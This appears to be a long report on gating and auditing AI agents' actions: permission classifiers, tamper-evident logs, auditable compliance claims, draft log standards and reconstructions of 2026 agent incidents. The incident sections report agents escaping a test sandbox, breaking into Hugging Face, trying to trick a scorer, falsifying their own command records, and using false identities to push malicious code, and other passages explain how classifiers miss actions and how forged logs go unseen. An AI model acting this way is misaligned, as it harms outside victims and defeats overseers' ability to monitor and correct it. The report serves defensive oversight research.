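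*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Aegis, a prototype that some of the same researchers built. Aegis intercepts an agent's call to a tool, scans the arguments for signs of danger and applies configured rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and one call in 100 was delayed by more than 23.1 milliseconds. The language model typically takes one to 30 seconds to produce its next step, so even the slower checks would be hard to notice.

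Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2 percent). The researchers chose the attacks by hand. Even if they had sampled real attacks at random, a gate that misses 6 percent of real attacks would have about a one in 20 chance of blocking all 48.

Neither delay includes the time a person takes to answer when Aegis holds a call. The records also take up storage. Rhodes and Kang estimate that 10,000 tasks a day would produce about 330 megabytes of compressed events in 30 days, but the stored inputs could take 10 to 100 times as much space for agents that read long documents.

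### Rules, a model or a person

Fixed rules give the same answer to the same request, and their owner can test them in advance. They work poorly when the decision depends on what a user meant. For example, a rule can block the deletion of a storage volume, but it cannot determine whether "clean up old branches" refers only to copies of code on the developer's computer or also to copies shared with colleagues. A second AI model can take the user's words into account, although it will sometimes misinterpret them. A person may know what the user wants but has limited attention.

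Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally prompted users to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97 percent.

A high approval rate could mean that most commands were safe, which Anthropic accepts is likely. Other figures are harder to explain by the safety of the commands. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which could do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

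In auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for several plans in August 2026, a model replaces most permission prompts. Reading and searching files needs no check. Editing files within the project doesn't either, because the developer can review and undo the changes. The model, a classifier, decides whether to allow most other actions. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage checks the flagged actions again.

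The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve a command. It also withholds the files and web pages that the agent has read, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. As a result, the classifier may be unable to distinguish a job number that the agent found in a database from one that it made up.

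In Anthropic's original test, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of 10,000 real actions by the company's employees. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4 percent, or about 40 actions, but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 percent. The 17 percent figure comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In a separate set of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, the full classifier missed 5.7 percent.

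In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as covered by the user's consent. One user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. Limiting an approval to an action's exact arguments avoids this kind of error, but someone then has to approve those arguments.

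After a refusal, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. An agent that kept trying variants of a forbidden action might have one approved before reaching either limit. If each variant had an independent 17 percent chance of approval, at least one of three would be approved about 43 percent of the time. Real variants resemble one another, so the actual chance is probably lower.

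For the 2026 study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, knowing that someone was evaluating them but not on what. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of them.

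The testers' own code was not at risk, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because even early in a session the testers caught only about 17 percent of the dangerous commands, compared with about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

| Who decides | Typical delay | Harmless actions stopped | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
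| Scans and rules (Aegis) | 8.3 ms | 1.2% of 500 | None of 48 chosen attacks |
| Model (Anthropic, earlier test) | Not published | 0.4% of 10,000 | 17% of 52 real cases; 5.7% of 1,000 artificial ones |
| Model (Anthropic, 2026 study) | Not published | Not measured | 11% of 1,053 |
| Person (Anthropic, 2026 study) | Until the person answers | Not measured | 86.4% of 1,053 |

Only the last two rows compare performance on the same commands. The Aegis results do not show that rules work better than a model, because the attacks were different. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says only that the classifier may have a small effect on delay and cost.

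Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap.

Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, found further weaknesses in the classifier using artificial attacks. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to hide malicious instructions in material that agents would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09 percent with the permission checks switched off, so most of the resistance came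 from the models, and the test gives little evidence about how well the checks work.

### Harm that passes the gate

A gate that checks each action separately can allow a series of permitted steps that together cause harm. If a wholesaler's agent may pay up to £1,000 without approval, it could pay a thief £9,500 in one day through ten payments of £950. A daily limit of £2,000 for each payee would stop the third payment, much as an enforced position limit would have stopped Knight Capital's orders.

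Data theft is harder to catch with a running total. An agent might have permission to read customer records and to send emails, but not to email the records. Nian and colleagues give a rule for such cases: after reading a certain class of data, the agent may not contact an outside service until the sensitive parts have been removed. The gate therefore has to keep a record of what the agent has read, and track the data when the agent passes work to another agent. Anthropic's classifier checks these handovers because the second agent receives the first one's instructions as if they came from the user.

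Such rules catch only the combinations that someone has anticipated. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that his design does not stop an agent that divides a harmful goal into legitimate steps. He compares the agent to a doctor who follows every procedure while writing a prescription for an illegitimate purpose, and suggests that people review unusual patterns.

The rules may also be wrong. Rhodes and Kang state that a contract that authorises something harmful will produce a valid proof of a harmful action. Salfeld-Nebgen's gate covers only the actions that an organisation has classified as risky, and it can check who signed a fact but not whether the fact is true. His software example has a related weakness. If the agent wrote both the program and the tests, it could reach 80 percent coverage with tests that check almost nothing. The testing service would correctly report that the tests had passed,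 and the two human reviewers would have to notice the problem.

Defenders of gates can reply that fixed rules can at least be inspected. An organisation can run last month's requests through a proposed rule and see which it would have stopped, as Google does with its dry runs. This makes it easier to spot rules that are too strict than ones that are too loose, because last month's requests may not include the harmful request that a loose rule would let through.

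The most direct objection to involving people at all is that they approve requests out of habit. One reply is to ask them less often and about larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections probably concern a plan's quality rather than danger, but they show that users are reading the plans. However, a plan does not contain the exact arguments of every later command, so the gate still has to check each command against the plan.

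Another approach is to make mistakes reversible, as Railway did, and require human approval only for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its study suggests that an ordinary yes-or-no prompt is a poor way to get that review, even early in a session. For the wholesaler's deletion, a better prompt would state that the command will permanently remove 48,210 invoices from the live database, and could require the manager to type the database's name. The study did not test such prompts.

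## Whether an AI agent's own record can be audited

An AI model only produces text. A separate program called a harness, such as Claude Code, sends the model its task, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. The harness usually writes the log too, so someone investigating a deleted database may have little evidence besides that log.

SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, can produce a misleading log even without tampering. It accepts one tool call per reply, but models sometimes send several. SWE-agent then rejects the whole reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor its own rejection. It treats a call with an unacceptable argument the same way. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found such omissions in 19 of 28 runs of the unmodified program. The rejected calls never ran, so they did no damage. But the log shows no gap, so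 an investigator who used it to find out what the model had tried to do would get the wrong answer.

Most of the other logs in the study were sound. The team compared 365 unaltered logs from five harnesses with an outside record and found 33 that would mislead a reader. Nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

The team also examined sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, one of them with a checksum, but the framework wrote the log in all three. The team used an AI model to read the source code and required it to quote a file and line for every finding. A model from another company also found no record that could be checked independently. Nobody checked this result by hand, and the sample left out products whose source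 code is not public, such as Claude Code.

### A valid chain of false entries

Dai and colleagues tested whether a hash chain would help by adding one to the log of a harness, aider, and making aider write false entries as it ran. In 14 runs the log omitted the model's reply, and in another 14 it included a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

The chain worked as designed, but aider computed each fingerprint from an entry that was already false. Forward-secure keys would not have helped either, because aider wrote false entries from the start.

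### What readers noticed

A careful reader might still spot a false log from its contents. To measure this, the team had five harnesses work on fourteen programming tasks that each took at most seven minutes. They then removed, changed or added one entry in each of 115 of the resulting logs. They repaired their method until a strong AI model, shown the original and altered versions side by side, could pick out the altered ones no more often than by chance.

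Three AI models and a panel of twenty people then read the logs one at a time:

| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Unaltered logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at telling altered logs from honest ones, and it detected about half of the alterations. Gemini detected more, but only by also flagging two in five honest logs as altered.

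False alarms matter most when tampering is rare. If someone had altered 100 of an organisation's 10,000 logs, then at these rates Claude would flag 49 altered logs and 495 unaltered ones, so about one flag in 11 would be correct. Gemini would flag 85 altered logs and 4,158 unaltered ones, so about one flag in 50 would be correct.

The models reading the logs were worse at detecting aider's missing replies. When asked directly whether each log was faithful, Claude called seven of the 14 logs with an omission unfaithful, but also five of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek suspected the faithful logs more often than the incomplete ones. A better model might catch more clumsy forgeries, but it can't detect an omission that leaves no trace in the text.

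The logs still helped the models find what had gone wrong. The models correctly named the fault in 74 to 91 percent of runs when they had the log, and in 17 percent or fewer when they had only the final code. But they overestimated how well the evidence supported their answers. A mechanical check found that they had overstated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of what they quoted rested on more than the agent's own words.

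### A second record outside the harness

A harness has to communicate with the model and act on a computer, and another program can record both. Dai and colleagues put one recorder between the harness and the model to save every request and reply. A second recorder logged each program that started and each file that changed. The team calls the combined records a ledger, which the harness cannot edit.

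Software then compares the ledger with the harness's log to find ledger items that the log omits, and log items missing from the ledger, which the harness invented or changed. The software needs a short list of exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself, such as an error message it sends to the model.

| Test | Altered logs reported | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
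| aider writing false entries | 28 of 28 | Not measured |
| Five harnesses with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions chosen beforehand, 1 with all exemptions |
| Three harnesses with GPT-5.5 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses, run later | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The GPT-5.5 test is the best evidence, because the team fixed every rule and exemption before the runs began. In the DeepSeek test, they wrote some exemptions after reading the logs, which makes the result of only one false alarm look better than it should.

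The count of zero false alarms in the GPT-5.5 test covers only reports of invented or changed entries. The software also correctly reported omissions in 15 of the 84 unaltered logs, where SWE-agent had dropped tool calls. With only 84 logs, the test would produce no false alarms about one time in 20 even if the true rate were 3.5 percent.

One of the two missed alterations changed the output of the last command in a run. The harness never sent that output back to the model, so the ledger had no copy to compare it with.

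The team also gave an AI model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add a false entry that the software would miss. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the log succeeded, because the software checked only whether the sentence had occurred, not how many times. A one-line change fixed this and stopped all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also wrongly flagged two of 21 unaltered logs from one harness.

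A harness can also give the model false information. In another 14 runs, the team changed the output of any failing software test to a pass before it reached the model or the log. The false result also entered the ledger, in the half that records messages to the model. The other half contained the exit code, a number that a program returns to signal success or failure, which exposed the change in all 11 runs in which a test failed.

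The researchers designed both the alterations and the software that detected them, and the short programming tasks they used are simpler than a month of an agent's work in a business. But they registered their predictions in advance and reported the ones that failed, including 14 of the 59 for the later experiments.

### One claim about email

A firm may also have to show that its agent followed a rule over a whole month. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) works through an invented example in which a firm uses an agent to summarise documents and email them, and says that "a person approves every external email".

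Zhao calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reads the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The claim "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these, so nobody can check it as it stands.

The firm's revised claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March met version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires each such email to have a grant, a permission issued by a separate authorisation server. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the email is sent.

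The auditor uses three records: the agent's log, the server's log of grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway that all external email must pass through. The records support the claim if they cover every relevant email and show that each one complied. They contradict it if they show that at least one did not. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor states which record is missing.

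Zhao considers five states of the evidence:

- State A. The auditor has only the agent's settings, which include an approval step. Settings do not record what the agent sent, so the claim is undecidable.
- State B. The server's log contains a person's approval at 10:02:11 for an email labelled tx-19. The gateway delivered it four seconds later, to the same recipient and with the same attachment, and the agent's log agrees. This email complied, but the claim about March is still undecidable because the auditor has not matched the other emails.
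- State C. Email tx-23 went to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window but no grant, and the server's complete log has no grant for it either. The claim about March is contradicted.
- State D. The agent's log names no grant for email tx-31, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. A grant may once have existed, so the verdict on this email is undecidable.
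- State E. The agent's log is signed and its hash chain verifies. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have used the account. The verdict on the fourth email is undecidable.

Email tx-23 contradicts the claim regardless of what the auditor finds about the other emails. The user may have meant to send it, and the confirmation may have been genuine, but the firm cannot show that anyone approved that recipient and that attachment in the way its policy requires.

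None of the five states supports the claim. To support it, the auditor would need a complete gateway log for March and a valid grant for every email the agent sent.

### Three conditions for supporting a claim

Zhao draws three conditions from the case.

The first is coverage by an independent record, which must be able to reveal actions the agent left out of its own log. The gateway provided such a record in State E. Financial auditors use one when they start from a supplier's statement and look for each invoice in the company's books.

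An approval must also be bound to the action's arguments, meaning the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient and attachment. A record that someone approved "send email" does not show that they approved sending a contract to a journalist. The person does not have to approve every email separately, because one approval can cover several named documents for one recipient.

The third condition is that the record has both integrity, meaning nobody has changed its entries, and completeness, meaning no entries are missing. Signatures and hash chains provide evidence only of integrity. In State E, the agent's log passed those checks even though an email may have been missing from it.

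### Two worlds with the same log

Zhao proves that an agent's own log can never support a claim that every action complied. The proof compares two possible histories of the same month. In both, the agent sends emails a and b with valid grants. In the second, it also sends email c without a grant and leaves it out of its log.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | a, b | a, b, c |
| Agent's log | a, b | a, b |
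| Every email had a grant | True | False |
| Gateway's log | a, b | a, b, c |

A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. Suppose the rule reads only the agent's log, L, and returns the verdict V(L).

1. The log is the same in both worlds, so the rule returns the same verdict in both.
2. If V(L) is "supported", the rule is wrong in World 2.
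3. If V(L) is "contradicted", it is wrong in World 1.
4. The only verdict left for a sound rule is "undecidable".

The argument applies to any log the agent writes. If the claim that the agent followed the policy is false, a verdict of "supported" is wrong. If the claim is true, the agent could instead have taken one more action that broke the policy and not recorded it. The log would have been identical, so the same verdict would have been wrong in that case.

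A hash chain does not help, because its fingerprints depend only on the entries in L, which are the same in both worlds. A signature, or a checkpoint of the agent's log held by an outsider, does not help for the same reason. The gateway's log can help because it differs between the worlds.

Refuting the claim that every email had a grant is easier, because one email without a grant makes it false, however many other records are missing. The auditor needs a grant log that is complete for the relevant period and evidence that the agent sent the email. In State C she has both. In State D she lacks the complete log, and in State E she cannot establish who sent the email.

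The proof assumes that the agent may omit actions but never invents them, and that the independent records are accurate. The aider experiment shows that a harness can invent entries. Allowing for invented entries does not make the agent's log more reliable, because the two worlds above remain possible. It does weaken the case against tx-23, because the gateway identifies only the account that sent the email, and the auditor relies on the agent's own entry to attribute the email to the agent.

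One could object that this standard is too strict, because financial auditors check only a sample of transactions and give an opinion with reasonable confidence. Zhao deliberately leaves sampling out. If 5 percent of a large number of emails broke the policy, a random sample of 60 would miss all of them only about 4.6 percent of the time. But the auditor has to draw the sample from the gateway's log, because a sample from the agent's log can never include an email that the agent left out.

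The conditions are necessary but not sufficient. If the agent can send email without going through the gateway, the gateway's log will be incomplete too. Zhao did not test the method on a real agent.

### Three proposed formats

Several groups are trying to standardise what agents' logs contain. Three proposals from 2026 are Internet-Drafts, the working documents of the IETF, which lapse after six months unless someone renews or replaces them. A "must" in a draft applies only to people who choose to follow the draft. Legal duties to keep logs come from legislation such as the EU's AI Act.

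The IETF's working group on workload identity has adopted one of the three, a draft on agents' identities and permissions. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the draft, not that the IETF has approved it. The draft began as *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), and a working-group version replaced it in September.

In their July text, Kasselman and colleagues have an authorisation server decide what an agent may do. Confirmations that the agent gets from its user in the agent's own window "do not by themselves constitute authorization", so the agent must also obtain a grant from the server. This distinction between a confirmation and a grant decided the verdict on tx-23.

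The draft also requires tamper-evident logs of the server's decisions and of later steps such as withdrawing access. Each entry must include the agent, the user it acts for, the tool, the action requested, the decision and the time. The draft does not require the action's arguments, and according to Zhao neither does the September version. An entry could therefore show that the agent had permission to send email without showing the recipient.

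The other two drafts are individual proposals that no working group has adopted. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) focuses on when the harness or gateway writes each entry. Because an entry written after an action cannot prove that anyone checked the action first, the draft requires each entry to state whether it was written before, during or after the action. It also requires refusals to be logged beforehand. An AI system that EU law classes as high-risk would write two entries for any action that changes something outside the system, one with the decision and one with the result.

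The label alone is weak evidence, because a dishonest program can write "before" on an entry it makes afterwards. Sharif forbids this and proposes a signed timestamp from an outside service as a remedy, but doesn't require one.

In *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, Farley (2026) proposes a signed receipt for each decision. The receipt records which tool the agent asked for, whether the gate allowed it, and when. It can also include a fingerprint of the policy that applied. Farley warns that a receipt marked "allow" is not evidence that the action took place. Showing that it did requires a second receipt after the tool has run.

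| | Kasselman and colleagues | Sharif | Farley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | Authorisation decision | Decision, compulsory for refusals and for high-risk systems' outside actions | Signed receipt for the decision |
| After the action | Changes to access; the result is not a minimum field | Result, in a second entry | Result, in a separate receipt if needed |
| Arguments | Not among the minimum fields | Fingerprint only | Optional fingerprint |
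| Who writes it | The organisation running the agent | The agent at low trust levels, preferably a separate component at higher ones | Whoever makes the decision |

For tx-19, Sharif's format would give the auditor a fingerprint of everything the agent passed to its email tool. She could compare it with the email the gateway delivered if she had every detail in exactly the same form. The minimum fields in Kasselman and colleagues' draft would not let her compare the recipients.

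Farley's draft explains the limits of a chain of receipts most clearly. An issuer can remove the latest receipts, often the ones it would most like to hide, and nobody will notice unless someone outside its control holds a checkpoint. Farley also says that an issuer's claim in a receipt that another organisation verified a fact counts as independent evidence only if that organisation signed the claim with a key the issuer does not control.

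Farley's company publishes software that issues these receipts, so it has an interest in the format's adoption.

### What a second record costs

Storage is the easiest overhead to estimate. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the ledger had to be at least 1.08 times the size of the logs it checked. The team's version was 2.78 times the size, because two harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the ledger kept each copy. An organisation that produces 10 gigabytes of agent logs a month would need about 11 to 28 gigabytes of extra storage each month for the ledger.

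A second record also creates a second copy of private information. The ledger in the Hearsay study contained everything that passed between the harness and the model, which in a business could include customers' letters or medical details. Zhao recommends keeping only what the verdict depends on. For the email policy, this would be the sender, the recipient, the time and the attachment's fingerprint, but not the text. However, an investigator may later need information that those fields don't contain.

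Fingerprints protect privacy less than they appear to. Someone can guess the contents and check whether the fingerprint matches, even though Sharif states that nobody can reverse a fingerprint. If a log contains the fingerprint of a payment and an employee knows everything except the amount, there are only a million possibilities up to £10,000, counting in pence, and a computer can try them all in seconds. Farley describes an optional method that prevents this by adding a secret random value to each field before computing its fingerprint. However, Farley's draft bans raw tool arguments from receipts but elsewhere allows a preview of the first 256 characters of the data, which could include those arguments.

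Privacy law may also require an organisation to delete an entry, which would normally break the hash chain. In Sharif's format, a marker replaces the entry and keeps its original hash, so an auditor can still check the rest of the chain. She can see that an entry is missing and read the stated reason, but she cannot tell whether the operator deleted it to protect a customer or to hide a mistake.

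Reconciling the two records takes continuing work. Each log format in the Hearsay study needed its own rule of 15 to 26 lines to divide the log into comparable items, and a harness update that changed the format could require a new rule. The exemptions also take work. With only those chosen beforehand, the software wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs in the DeepSeek test. At that rate, an organisation with 1,000 runs a day would have about 320 false alarms a day to investigate, compared with about nine if it used all the exemptions.

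Some mismatches also need a person to resolve them. For the fourth email in State E, that person could spend an afternoon checking who had used the account. Recording which program sent each email would make this quicker, but the firm has to set that up before the email goes out.

The auditor then has to trust whoever writes the second record. In the Hearsay study, the operator who ran the agents also ran the ledger, and an operator who falsified both records would leave the auditor nothing to check them against. Dai and colleagues therefore retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 exchanges in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. A provider's copies can expose a dishonest operator, but they contain only the messages to and from the model, not what happened on the operator's computer. The provider may also have a stake in a dispute about how its model behaved.

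Zhao's three records have a similar weakness, because they come from three teams in the same firm. The proof assumes that the people under audit cannot alter the gateway log or the server log, but an executive might be able to order changes to all three records. The recipients' mail servers may hold delivery records that the firm cannot change, though the firm's auditor may have no right to see them.

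## Reconstructing the 2026 agent intrusions from logs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it, but not who. OpenAI had records of its agents' work but did not know that they had attacked Hugging Face. The companies identified the agents as the attackers a week after the attack ended, when they compared evidence.

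The test used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a specified software flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they could install software through an internal package service, and they used that service to get out.

### Warnings before the attack

The main dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

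| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run posts the first message to other agents on the package service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service, and an OpenAI team notices forbidden access around this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of the package service and shut it down |
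| 7 July | Tests resume with a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish separate reports |

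The staff who answered the alert on 27 June traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service as a message board. They advised that the test did not need to stop. The break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance.

Knight Capital's staff had generally not read the emails that might have warned them. OpenAI's staff did read the alert and investigated it, but no rule required them to stop the test.

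### How the companies matched their evidence

Hugging Face detected the attack with software that uses AI to sort security alerts, and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Three days later it still did not know which model had driven the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems, and staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. Staff found credentials for Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights this detail from OpenAI's conference presentation. Hugging Face's evidence also contained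 the address of OpenAI's package service and the same outside account.

The alert on 19 July concerned later activity that was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover its role, unless Hugging Face had traced the address first.

### Two and a half days or four and a half

Accounts of the attack give different durations because they count from different events. Each period below ends at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, the time of the last action that Hugging Face recovered.

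| Starting point | Time (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt service | 8 July, 00:06 | 5.6 days |
| First action that Hugging Face recovered | 9 July, 02:28 | 4.5 days |
| A Hugging Face server first reveals secret data | 11 July, 04:38 | 2.4 days |

The last row matches Hugging Face's figure of "roughly two and a half days inside our infrastructure", quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The 4.5 days also include the time the agents spent taking over an outside computer and preparing to use it as a base. Of about 17,600 recovered actions, 7,677 (44 percent) took place on 11 July, according to daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

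### What each record counted

OpenAI brought in researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, who reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

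*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a technical account in which Hugging Face grouped the 17,600 actions it could recover, including commands and other steps, into about 6,280 clusters. The number of actions cannot be compared with the 70,000 messages, because one agent could take many actions and many messages had nothing to do with Hugging Face. The account refers to "the agent" in the singular, but a victim cannot easily tell from the commands it receives how many agents sent them.

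The two investigations also reached different conclusions about motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of its 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

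### Missing and falsified entries

Hugging Face took much of its record from the outside computer that the agents had used as a base. It retrieved some of the agents' logs from there while stopping the attack, then matched them with logs from its own servers. The agents had encrypted many of their commands, and an AI model helped decipher most of them.

Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions, and a copy of the main message board. They found several gaps:

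- The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The team estimated these and checked its method against exact times for 20 actions.
- Some transcripts ended early, and others lost recent activity when an agent's container reset. The team estimated that it had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.
- Agents also communicated elsewhere, including through files on outside services.
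- Virtually all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, so they did not cover the warnings in May and June.

To check for missing agents, the team picked 100 random messages from the board and looked in its transcripts for the action that created each one. It concluded that the agents in those transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's relevant activity. The board was a second record to sample from, like the mail gateway's log in the email audit.

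But the board was not fully independent either. By 19 July agents had administrator access to the machines that ran it, and OpenAI did not copy it until 20 July. Wijk and colleagues thought agents probably had not deleted or edited messages, but could not rule it out. A daily checkpoint held on a separate system would have let them check whether any message written before the last checkpoint had been deleted or edited.

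In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, an agent falsified the record of a command or its output. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears with the output "SPOOFTEST". All the cases the team found were small, obvious tests, and the steps that set up the deception were still visible. The team might have missed more skilful falsification.

OpenAI's report is more reassuring. OpenAI acknowledges that models tried to tamper with their records, but states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues had not seen that report before they published theirs. OpenAI may have meant different logs or attempts, but the 96 transcripts are specific evidence that its records contained false entries.

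The agents tampered with the evidence because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, although OpenAI had not set up that check. The prospect of a review did not deter them, and they spent days on ways to falsify the evidence.

### More text than people could read

The transcripts were often many millions of tokens long, tokens being the word fragments that a language model processes. If they averaged two million tokens each, the set contained 2.6 billion. A person reading 250 words a minute, or about 330 tokens, would need roughly 66 years of full-time work to read the set. At the highest rate OpenAI allowed the investigators, 400 million tokens a minute, models could read it in under seven minutes.

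The team therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and checked selected passages by hand. The work used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI over six days and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One of these agents missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The team also worried that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, might mislead them. They did not notice it doing so, but were not confident that they would have.

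Safeguards on the commercial models Hugging Face tried first blocked its requests to analyse the attack, because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from reaching another company. It reported finishing the analysis in hours rather than the usual days.

The outside investigation depended heavily on OpenAI, which chose the dates, supplied the transcripts and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They took no payment, and their remit did not cover OpenAI's response to the incident. According to The Decoder, METR has acknowledged that fully investigating such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months.

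### An Australian portal and a UK test

An OpenAI agent reportedly opened non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026. The agency was not told until 10 September, 84 days later. A website's logs can show which files it sent, but a successful request may look routine, and organisations often delete old logs. If the portal kept its logs for 60 days, it would have deleted the entries for 18 June 24 days before the agency knew to look for them.

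The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered its own incident much sooner. Its *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

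In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. A maintainer refused. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

That hour measures the response and excludes the time taken to detect the unauthorised activity, which had begun on 25 July. AISI acknowledges that general security monitoring caught it after the fact and that nobody had built monitoring to watch the test as it ran. A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison, shows that the main sequence lasted 34.5 hours. During that time an outsider publicly warned that the code was malicious, and the agent went on to post denials.

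| Case and first relevant action | Time to detection | Time to attribution | Time to notification | Harm that nobody could undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11 July | About 2 days, by Hugging Face | 9 days | 9 days, by OpenAI | Agents copied private code and data, and put some of the data in public repositories |
| Australian portal, 18 June | At most 84 days | At most 84 days | 84 days | An agent had opened non-public files |
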